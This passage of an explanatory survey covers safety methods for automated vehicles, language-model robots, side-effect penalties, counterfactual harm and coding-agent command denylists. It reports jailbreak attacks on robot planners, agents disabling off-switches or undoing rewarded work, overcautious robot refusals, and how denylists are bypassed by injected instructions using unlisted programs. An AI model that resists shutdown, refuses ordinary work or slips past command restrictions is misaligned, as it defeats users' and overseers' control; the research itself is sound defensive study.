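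The new rules also have to cover city streets. They rely less on pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once it is on the road, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Under proposed guidance in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no single method would be preferred. A manufacturer could therefore use RSS as part of its argument, but would not have to. A UN working group plans to discuss how to assess the competent and careful driver standard at its meeting on 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

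Other wordings come closer to RSS. A European Commission text requires that an automated vehicle cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents. Britain's law commissions considered requiring automated vehicles to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. In June 2026 the Department for Transport instead proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver, partly to match the UN. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for a machine. One warned that a higher standard might make the cars so cautious that human drivers around them became more aggressive.

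One proposal in the UN discussions would stop listing a collision as an example of failing the requirements, because an automated vehicle does not cause every collision it is in and cannot avoid every one (GlobalAutoRegs). The draft regulation also treats excessive caution as a fault, since a vehicle must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A proposed revision clarifies that a car joining from an on-ramp does not break this rule merely by making others adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs).

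Even the list of road users the car must look out for is unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals. The draft already describes how animals behave on roads in as much detail as it does for pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

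## Robots that take orders in plain language

A robot can stay within the distance and force limits in factory standards and still create a hazard, for example by parking in front of a fire exit or gently setting down a hot pan a metre from a two-year-old. These hazards depend on what the objects are, who is nearby and what the place is for, none of which appears in a formula about positions and speeds. They are also hard to list in advance when anyone can give a robot a new order in an ordinary sentence.

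*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need the same movement. In one pair the robot hands a baby a toy or a knife, and in another it puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The team tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. One model, trained only on harmless tasks, controlled a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. It completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

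The small gap between these figures is weak evidence of caution. In a simulated task of pushing an object into a slot or a power socket, the same model reached the last moment before completion in 78% of harmless runs and 80% of dangerous ones. When it failed to finish a dangerous task, it was often only because it fumbled the object.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which translates general rules into temporal logic for the place where a robot is working. A language model plans the route of the paper's wheeled robot by calling functions such as `goto` for a region and `inspect` for an object. As it drives, the robot builds a map of the regions it can reach and the people and objects in them.

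The designer writes a few rules, such as "do not harm anyone", "respect privacy" and "stay away from hazardous areas". A separate language model receives the rules, the list of functions and the current map, and writes constraints with a reason for each. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to manipulate it.

In one published example, the map showed two people in a region called ground_21. From the rule against harming anyone, the model derived

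$$G(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{ground\_21}))$$

because driving there might cause a collision. As in the formula for the water tank, $G$ means "at every step". The planner had proposed driving to ground_21 and exploring it. A program turned this plan into a sequence of actions and ran it through an automaton built from the constraints, which accepts only sequences that satisfy them. The first action broke the constraint, so the program rejected the plan.

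Ravichandran and colleagues describe the next step as following the original plan as far as the constraints allow. But the algorithm they print returns the plan unchanged if it meets the constraints, and otherwise returns only the safety formula. Suppose a plan is to look at a desk, cross ground_21 and look at a plant, and crossing ground_21 is forbidden. The smallest repair would be to go around ground_21, but the algorithm discards all three steps.

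The constraints also change with the map. In a test with a real robot, the planner received an order to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from driving towards them.

### What the proof leaves out

The researchers prove that whatever the planner proposes, the result satisfies the safety formula. They do not prove that the formula expresses what the rule meant, and can only test this. The same example contains a constraint where the two come apart. To stop the robot from blocking an exit, the model wrote

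$$G\big(\text{goto}(\text{doorway\_1}) \rightarrow F(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{doorway\_1}))\big)$$

where $F$ means "now or at some later step". The model's stated reason was that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula only requires something to happen eventually. It also refers to the command to drive to the doorway, and not to the robot's being there. Read literally, it gives these results:

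| Plan | Satisfies the formula? | Leaves the robot in the doorway? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the doorway, then to the hall | Yes | No |
| Drive to the doorway | No | Yes |
| Drive to the doorway, then inspect the door | Yes | Yes |

The last plan passes because inspecting the door is not a command to drive to the doorway. A robot that is already in the doorway when a fire alarm sounds can satisfy the formula by doing nothing.

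This mistake came from the designers' instructions, not the language model. The instructions recommended this form for any rule about blocking a place. A closer translation would be $G(A \rightarrow X\,\neg A)$, where $A$ means "the robot is in the doorway" and $X$ means "at the next step". Someone would still have to limit how long a step can last.

### How many unsafe plans got through

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an exit, entering a hazardous area and secretly watching someone. They tried ten wordings of each in three simulated environments, which gave 210 runs per method of attack.

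| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans executed after a direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans executed after the strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe plans executed when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's map and constraints | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

On the real robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of 35 with it. Even if the attempts were independent, this result is consistent with RoboGuard failing up to about 10% of the time.

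The remaining failures came from wrong or missing constraints. In some runs, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, unsafe plans fell from 12.8% to 4.3% when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints.

The perfect score on safe tasks is less impressive because the tasks were easy, such as counting chairs, finding a place to sit and checking whether a door was closed. The constraints in the published example kept the robot out of every region with a person in it and forbade it to inspect a hammer or a drill, so a robot following them could not bring anyone a drink or check whether a carpenter's drill was on the bench.

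One remedy is to write different rules for different jobs. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. The robot then completed all its safe tasks, including triaging injured people, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map and takes time to reason. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of reasoning runs at about one cycle per second. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time, so it still needs a faster distance check to avoid hitting someone who steps in front of it.

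### Writing a constitution from photographs

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the rules in ordinary language instead of translating them into logic. They call a set of such rules a constitution. A model receives the constitution, an image or description of the scene, and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. Without a formula, nothing can be proved, so the method relies entirely on tests.

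The researchers generated the rules from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited it into the photograph. The first model then invented situations for the scene, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. For the chainsaw scene, it wrote a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

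This produced far too many rules, many of them overlapping. A merging procedure kept only the rules that the constitution didn't already cover and that created no ethical conflict. Another procedure amended the rules. A model invented a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewrote the rule to handle that case, and repeated this several times.

The researchers tested constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of scenes and instructions drawn from the photographs, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction. Agreement is the share of instructions for which the model's verdict, undesirable or not, matched people's.

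### General and specific rules

Sermanet and colleagues measured agreement twice. The second time, they told the model to reverse its notions of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. Comparing the two results shows how much guidance comes from the written rules and how much from the model's own judgment.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal model | Agreement, reversed values |
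|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

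With a normal model, general rules did about as well as specific ones. Even "Do no harm" reached 86.3%, although it adds almost nothing to what a model already knows. Specific rules made much more difference when the model's values were reversed. A model with bad values can still apply a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" because doing so requires no idea of what is good.

The researchers' headline figure of 84.3% averages the two scores in the last row. It is a reasonable measure of how much a constitution contains, but not a prediction of how a robot would behave, because it gives equal weight to a model with reversed values, which few owners would knowingly run. When a model with sound values used the longest constitution, its judgments still differed from people's on about one instruction in eight.

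That constitution is also about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, but this is hardly practical at that length. A small set of rules can do well on a narrower subject. On the questions drawn from hospital reports, a constitution of six generated rules reached 94.7% agreement, compared with 89.7% for the same model without rules.

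### What amendments fixed and what they broke

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that strictly followed it might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. An automatic amendment replaced the absolute ban with a duty to minimise harm, which would let the robot perform the surgery. This is the researchers' clearest case of an amendment fixing an overly restrictive rule, but it is a thought experiment.

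Five rounds of amendment raised agreement for the 32 generated rules from 79.1% to 86.7% with a normal model. Agreement counts missed harm and over-restriction together, so the gain could have come from reducing either. Ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse in both tests, and a single round lowered agreement for the 128 generated rules from 85.6% to 80.6%. Anyone who amends a constitution therefore has to retest it each time.

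In live demonstrations, one constitution blocked cutting a banana because it had a rule about fragile items. It also blocked cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral question that people disagree about. Another generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision. That would make a household robot nearly useless, but the researchers note that a healthcare facility might want its robots supervised at all times. Testing on one set of human judgments cannot settle which rule is right for both places.

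### Applying a rule to what the camera shows

A well-written rule helps little if the model cannot tell which objects it covers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a second version of ASIMOV. Leading models as of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the best model scored only 74% when judging how a proposed action would change the risk.

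Models did worse still when a rule concerned the robot's own body. For instance, a model was told that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kg, then had to point to the items in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers included a forbidden object. More time to reason helped, as did training on examples of reasoning about such limits. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is a problem because a robot often needs an answer quickly.

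Google DeepMind has since released a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. It plans a robot's tasks and supervises the model that moves the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls it the company's safest robotics model at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. The model can trigger a stop when someone comes too close. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether such a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

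### Refusing, asking or making the task safe

Chen and colleagues also tried to train the robot to refuse. They mixed the harmless demonstrations with an equal number in which the arm received a dangerous instruction, began to move and then withdrew. On the real arm, this cut completion of dangerous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, while completion of harmless tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. But they had generated the refusals from the same kinds of scenarios as the tests, so the result is only weak evidence of how the robot would handle unfamiliar hazards. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that looked or sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby.

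Their alternative was to leave the robot's model unchanged and have a separate vision-language model block dangerous actions. It caught every fire hazard, but also blocked a third of the harmless tasks in that category. It missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. Across all categories, it missed 23% of dangerous tasks and blocked 10% of harmless ones.

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out with a robot, according to *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026). The study gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control of a robot arm and five unsafe household tasks. One task was to put a "black brick", actually a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. Sometimes the danger lies in the user's purpose and is not visible. Karne and Balaji (2026) found in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot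 Executes* that a robot completed ordinary kitchen tasks just as often when the instruction gave a harmful reason as when it did not.

Refusal is also a crude response when a small change would make the task safe. In an example from *EMBGuard* (2026), a robot has to clean a sink that contains an electric blender. The guard flags wiping the sink as an electrical risk, and the robot moves the blender to the worktop. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests a wider range of responses, including asking the user a question, going ahead under added constraints and calling for human help. These responses preserve more useful work than a refusal, but they give the robot more freedom to act. Nobody asked the robot to move the blender, and a robot that rearranges a kitchen to make each task safe could cause other damage.

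## Penalising side effects instead of listing forbidden actions

Nobody can list in advance every way a robot might damage a kitchen or a file agent might lose someone's photos. Some researchers have therefore tried to define harm by how much an agent changes the world, and to subtract a penalty for that change from its reward. The agent may then take any action, but it loses more reward for disruptive ones.

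### Why an optimiser finds the gap in a ban

Suppose a file agent earns reward for each gigabyte of disk space it frees, and the largest folder on the disk holds 40 GB of family photos. Deleting the photos earns the most reward. If an engineer bans deleting photos, the agent may overwrite each one with an empty file, which frees the same space. If the engineer bans that too, the agent may shrink the photos to thumbnails and free 39 GB. The agent is still rewarded for destroying the photos after each ban, so the best remaining action is often similar to a banned one.

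The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what an AI turns to when its preferred action is blocked: the closest alternative that isn't. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. When its programmers penalise giving people heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one, and later to pay humans to administer heroin. Each fix seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of another option.

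The argument against listing forbidden actions applies when an agent searches for ways to reach a goal, has more possible actions than anyone can describe, and has designers who cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, an engineer can ban the centre square and check that none of the other eight achieves the same thing. The water-tank shield avoids the problem in a similar way. Its algorithm checks every action in all 602 states, so any loophole must come from something the model omits. Nobody can list every possible action for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

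Arbital supports the argument mainly with an analogy to people who obey the letter of a law and evade its spirit. One commenter, Paul, replied that reasonable people would not build an agent to "maximise this, except for these bad methods" because the design was hopeless. The article's author expected other designs to end up maximising something too. Arbital recommends confining an agent to approved strategies, which avoids the search for loopholes but rules out good ideas that nobody thought to approve.

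### Charging the agent for what it changes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP). The idea is that breaking or using up things usually makes many goals harder to achieve, including goals the designer forgot to mention. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's reward as

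$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The designer chooses $n$ auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. $Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ if it first took action $a$ in state $s$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for a change.

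For example, a robot might have to cross a grid two squares high and three wide. The top row contains, from left to right, the robot, a vase and the robot's destination. The bottom row has a charger on the left and two empty squares. The robot can reach its destination in two moves by driving through the vase, or in four by going around it.

One auxiliary goal is to reach the charger, and the other is to photograph the unbroken vase from the square below it. Each goal is worth 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to achieve it, including the present one, or 0 if it has become impossible.

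| First action | Charger | Photograph | Average change from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Drive right, breaking the vase | 0.729 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Drive down | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.086 |

Adding up every move, the penalty is 0.441$\lambda$ for the route through the vase and 0.338$\lambda$ for the detour. If arriving earns 1 and each move costs 0.02, the totals are:

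| $\lambda$ | Through the vase | Around the vase | Stay put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0 | Through the vase |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0 | Around the vase |
| 3 | −0.36 | −0.09 | 0 | Stay put |

The robot behaves well only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.39 and 2.7. The detour carries a penalty even though it damages nothing, because every move brings the robot nearer to some goals and further from others.

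The choice of auxiliary goals also matters. If reaching the charger were the only auxiliary goal, the penalty would be 0.154$\lambda$ for breaking the vase and 0.334$\lambda$ for going around it, which would push the agent towards breaking it. In their first experiments, on small grids, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

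A related method, relative reachability, asks which situations the agent can still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty for being in state $s$ instead of a baseline state $s'$ as

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. If delay doesn't matter, $R(s;x)$ is 1 when the agent can certainly reach $x$ from $s$ and 0 when it cannot reach $x$ at all.

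The vase grid has 11 states, 5 with the vase intact and 6 with it broken. Breaking the vase makes the 5 intact states unreachable, so the penalty is 5/11, or 0.45. Going around it incurs no penalty. This is closer to what people want than AUP, which penalises harmless movement, but it requires computing the reachability of every state from every state. That is 121 pairs in this grid, and far too many in any realistic setting. AUP needs only one estimate for each auxiliary goal.

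Both methods penalise change, so an agent may still cause damage if the reward is high enough. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility, because an agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs to make an omelette. But the designer has to set the penalty low enough that the agent will break the eggs and high enough that it won't break the vase, without knowing what else it might break.

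### Results in SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas, but nothing for leaving the green patterns alone. A single step can set off a long chain of changes. Agents trained only for reward did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

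Turner and colleagues tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted.

| Task | Reward, compared with ordinary training | Side effects, compared with ordinary training |
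|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a quiet grid | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Surprisingly, even such an arbitrary goal helped. The researchers suspect that wrecking patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But using four or eight auxiliary goals did not bring the improvement they expected, and they could not explain why.

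A simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP on some of the grids where no new cells appeared at random, but the agent earned less reward. On grids where new cells did appear at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically, because the grid kept changing whatever it did.

The weight mattered as much here as in the vase example. The researchers normally raised $\lambda$ to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They advise starting with a low weight so that the agent learns its task before the penalty for side effects becomes large, but this lets it do plenty of damage while learning. The main results also come from levels the agents had trained on. With more varied levels, side effects generally increased, though they stayed lower than with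 ordinary training.

### Loopholes in the penalty

A penalty for changing the world needs a baseline state to compare with the present one. Krakovna and colleagues tested the obvious choice, the agent's starting state, in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's task was to walk to a particular square. With this baseline, agents under both AUP and relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would change the world irreversibly.

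A better baseline here is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off the end of a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so every further moment with an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

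Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised for saving the vase only once, when it receives the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

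The same flaw can make the penalty for disabling an off-switch too small. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is 1. Comparing staying on with being shut down would have given a penalty of 250.

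The fix is to simulate what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it does nothing throughout. With this change, AUP passed all five of the researchers' small tests, including the one with the off-switch. But the agent then needs a model good enough to predict the consequences of inaction, which AUP doesn't otherwise require. The simulation also covers only a fixed number of steps, so it misses any later effects. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the effects over all future steps, but their recursive method assumes a world without chance events.

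A penalty that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, also fails to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses, and agents using it left the off-switch alone. However, penalising gains also discourages welcome improvements.

Comparing one step at a time can discourage an agent from undoing its own side effects. Suppose an agent opens a fridge to fetch milk. If it did nothing afterwards, the food would spoil, so opening the door carries a penalty. Closing the door saves the food but doesn't cancel that penalty, and under AUP it may add a second one for changing what would have happened.

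Measuring side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing works badly when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash and ruin the seats anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee on them. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define sensible default behaviour for every task, which is the kind of work the method was meant to avoid.

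These penalties also measure changes in the agent's abilities, which are only a rough stand-in for people's interests. An agent that emails someone's medical record to a stranger can still do nearly everything it could before, so the penalty may be close to zero.

### Comparing a person's fate with what would have happened

Another approach defines harm by what happens to people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% survive. In a group of 100 patients, the treatments would have these effects:

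| Patient's fate | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survives only if treated | 30 | 40 |
| Survives only if untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies either way | 20 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived without it, and Treatment 1 kills nobody. To measure this, Richens and colleagues choose a default action $\bar a$, here giving no treatment, and define the expected harm of action $a$ as

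$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid a] = \sum_{y,\,y^*} P(Y_a = y,\ Y_{\bar a} = y^*)\ \max\{0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

$Y_a$ is the patient's outcome under action $a$, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the same patient's outcome under the default, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the patient. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. An agent that maximises utility minus $\lambda$ times the harm will prefer Treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$.

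They applied this to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to clinical trial data. According to the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit of treatment by only 2%.

No patient both takes a drug and goes without it, so a trial can't show how many of the patients who died on the drug would have lived without it. A trial of either treatment would show 80% survival with the drug and 50% without, which is compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on that unknown number. The figure of 0.1 for Treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered without the drug and those who would not. Survival rates can't test that assumption, so justifying it requires knowledge of how the drug works.

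Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that judging treatments by how many patients they leave worse off can produce a circular ranking. In their invented example, every patient starts with latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active.

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/2 recover with side effects |
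| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis; 1/6 recover without side effects |

Latent tuberculosis is better for a patient than the multidrug-resistant form, which is better than the extensively drug-resistant form. Strong antibiotics therefore leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones. But no treatment leaves between 2/3 and 5/6 better off than weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that left at least half of patients better off could cycle through the three options forever.

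This is a serious problem for a rule that counts how many patients are worse off and changes its baseline with every comparison. It is less damaging to the formula above, which weighs how much worse off each patient is. If the default stays fixed, the formula gives every option a single score, so its ranking of the options cannot be circular.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers patients' average utility. A trial can measure the outcomes this requires, but the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example get the same score. The results also depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. Strong antibiotics came first and no treatment last under one plausible scale, but the order was exactly reversed under another.

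### Harm as something an agent causes

A simple comparison with what would have happened also fails when a second threat is waiting. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, yet she plainly harmed him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the definition on a theory of causation instead. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

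1. The person's outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

When testing the second condition, we can hold some facts as they actually were. Eve did not steal the clubs, and with that fact held fixed, Bob would have kept them if Alice had left them alone, so Alice harmed him. The default level explains why people judge similar omissions differently. Failing to tip a waiter counts as harm where waiters can expect tips, as in the United States, but not in countries where they can't.

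The researchers apply the definition to an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the other car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have. If we hold fixed that no crash occurred, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered, so the car harmed him. But without steering, the car would actually have crashed and injured him more, so it did not "strictly" harm him. Bob replies that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had warned him. If he is right, and the model includes a warning as an option, then the car did strictly harm him. Richens and colleagues' formula also gives zero harm if the default is to do nothing and positive harm if the default is to warn Bob.

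Each team has found cases that the other's definition seems to get wrong. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a terrible reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero under Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, so one can choose no treatment as the default instead. That handles the case, but the measured harm then depends heavily on which default someone chooses.

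Richens and colleagues respond with the example of an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the causal definition allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. They also object that checking every alternative and every set of fixed facts is impractical for large models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the problem is intractable in general but expect the models people need to be small. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they extend their definition to measure how much harm an action causes.

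Suppose a file agent deletes a folder an hour before a disk failure would have destroyed it. By the simple comparison, the agent did almost no harm, but by the causal definition it did harm, because the agent destroyed the folder. Before the command ran, a checker applying either definition would need to know what the folder was worth to its owner, what the owner was entitled to expect, and what would otherwise happen to the folder. In this case, it would have to predict the disk failure.

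## Lists of forbidden shell commands

Most coding agents rely on lists of forbidden commands for at least some of their bans. A checker can compare a command with a list much more easily than it can predict how much a deleted folder would have mattered to its owner.

A shell is a program that reads a line of text and runs the programs named in it. In the shell command `rm notes.txt`, `rm` is a program that deletes files and `notes.txt` is its argument, the file to delete. The language model inside a coding agent only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, passes the model's commands to the shell. The harness can also block a command.

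### Deny, allow or ask

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a common arrangement of three lists. The harness refuses any command on the denylist and runs any command on the allowlist without asking. For any other command, it asks for a decision, usually from the user but sometimes from a second model.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks its deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then its allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. In an example from Anthropic, a ban on every command that starts with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if the user has expressly allowed that command. OpenAI's agent Codex compares the opening words of a command with rules marked "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

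If a line chains several commands, Claude Code checks each one separately. A deny rule that matches any of them blocks the whole line, and the line runs without asking the user for permission only if every command is allowed. Commands in a built-in set that only read or display things, such as `ls`, need no rule to be allowed.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It reports that Codex lets people include sample commands in a rule, marked as ones the rule should or shouldn't match, and tests them when it loads the rule. These tests can catch a badly written rule but not a missing one.

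### How a perfectly implemented list can fail

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a predicate on a command's text, which returns true or false for a program and its arguments. A denylist $L$ blocks a command if any of its rules returns true, which makes the denylist a syntactic ban.

An operation, by contrast, is a change in the state of the system, such as a file ceasing to exist. It can be written as a function $o: S \to S$ from old states to new ones. Let $P(o)$ be the set of all commands that perform operation $o$, and $B(L)$ the set of all commands that the list blocks. The list blocks the operation at least partly if the two sets overlap. It blocks the operation fully only if it blocks every command that performs it:

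$$P(o) \cap B(L) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P(o) \subseteq B(L)$$

One project had six deny rules to stop its agent from displaying `.env` files, which often contain passwords. Each rule named a common program for viewing or searching text, such as `cat`. Even if the harness applied all six correctly, the agent could still display the files, because standard programs designed for other jobs can also print a file's contents.

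An incomplete list can still prevent accidents if the agent usually picks a listed program, but an attacker can choose an unlisted one every time. Chen and Lin assume such an attacker, who controls the agent's commands through instructions hidden in something the agent reads. The attacker may well know the list, since projects often store it with their public code.

### Testing 1,709 lists

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists written for Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode from projects on GitHub. The lists contained 13,332 rules, or about eight each. The study covered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group.

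To find out which programs could perform each operation, the researchers had a language model read the programs' documentation and suggest arguments. They ran each suggestion in an isolated copy of Debian Linux and checked for the effect. Deletion succeeded if a file they had put there was gone, and reading succeeded if a random string they had planted in a file appeared in the output. If a suggestion failed, the model could use the error message to repair it, up to five times. Each program had to perform the operation without being chained to others.

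Every gap the study reports is therefore based on a command that worked when the researchers ran it. The model may have missed other commands, so the lists could have more gaps than the study found.

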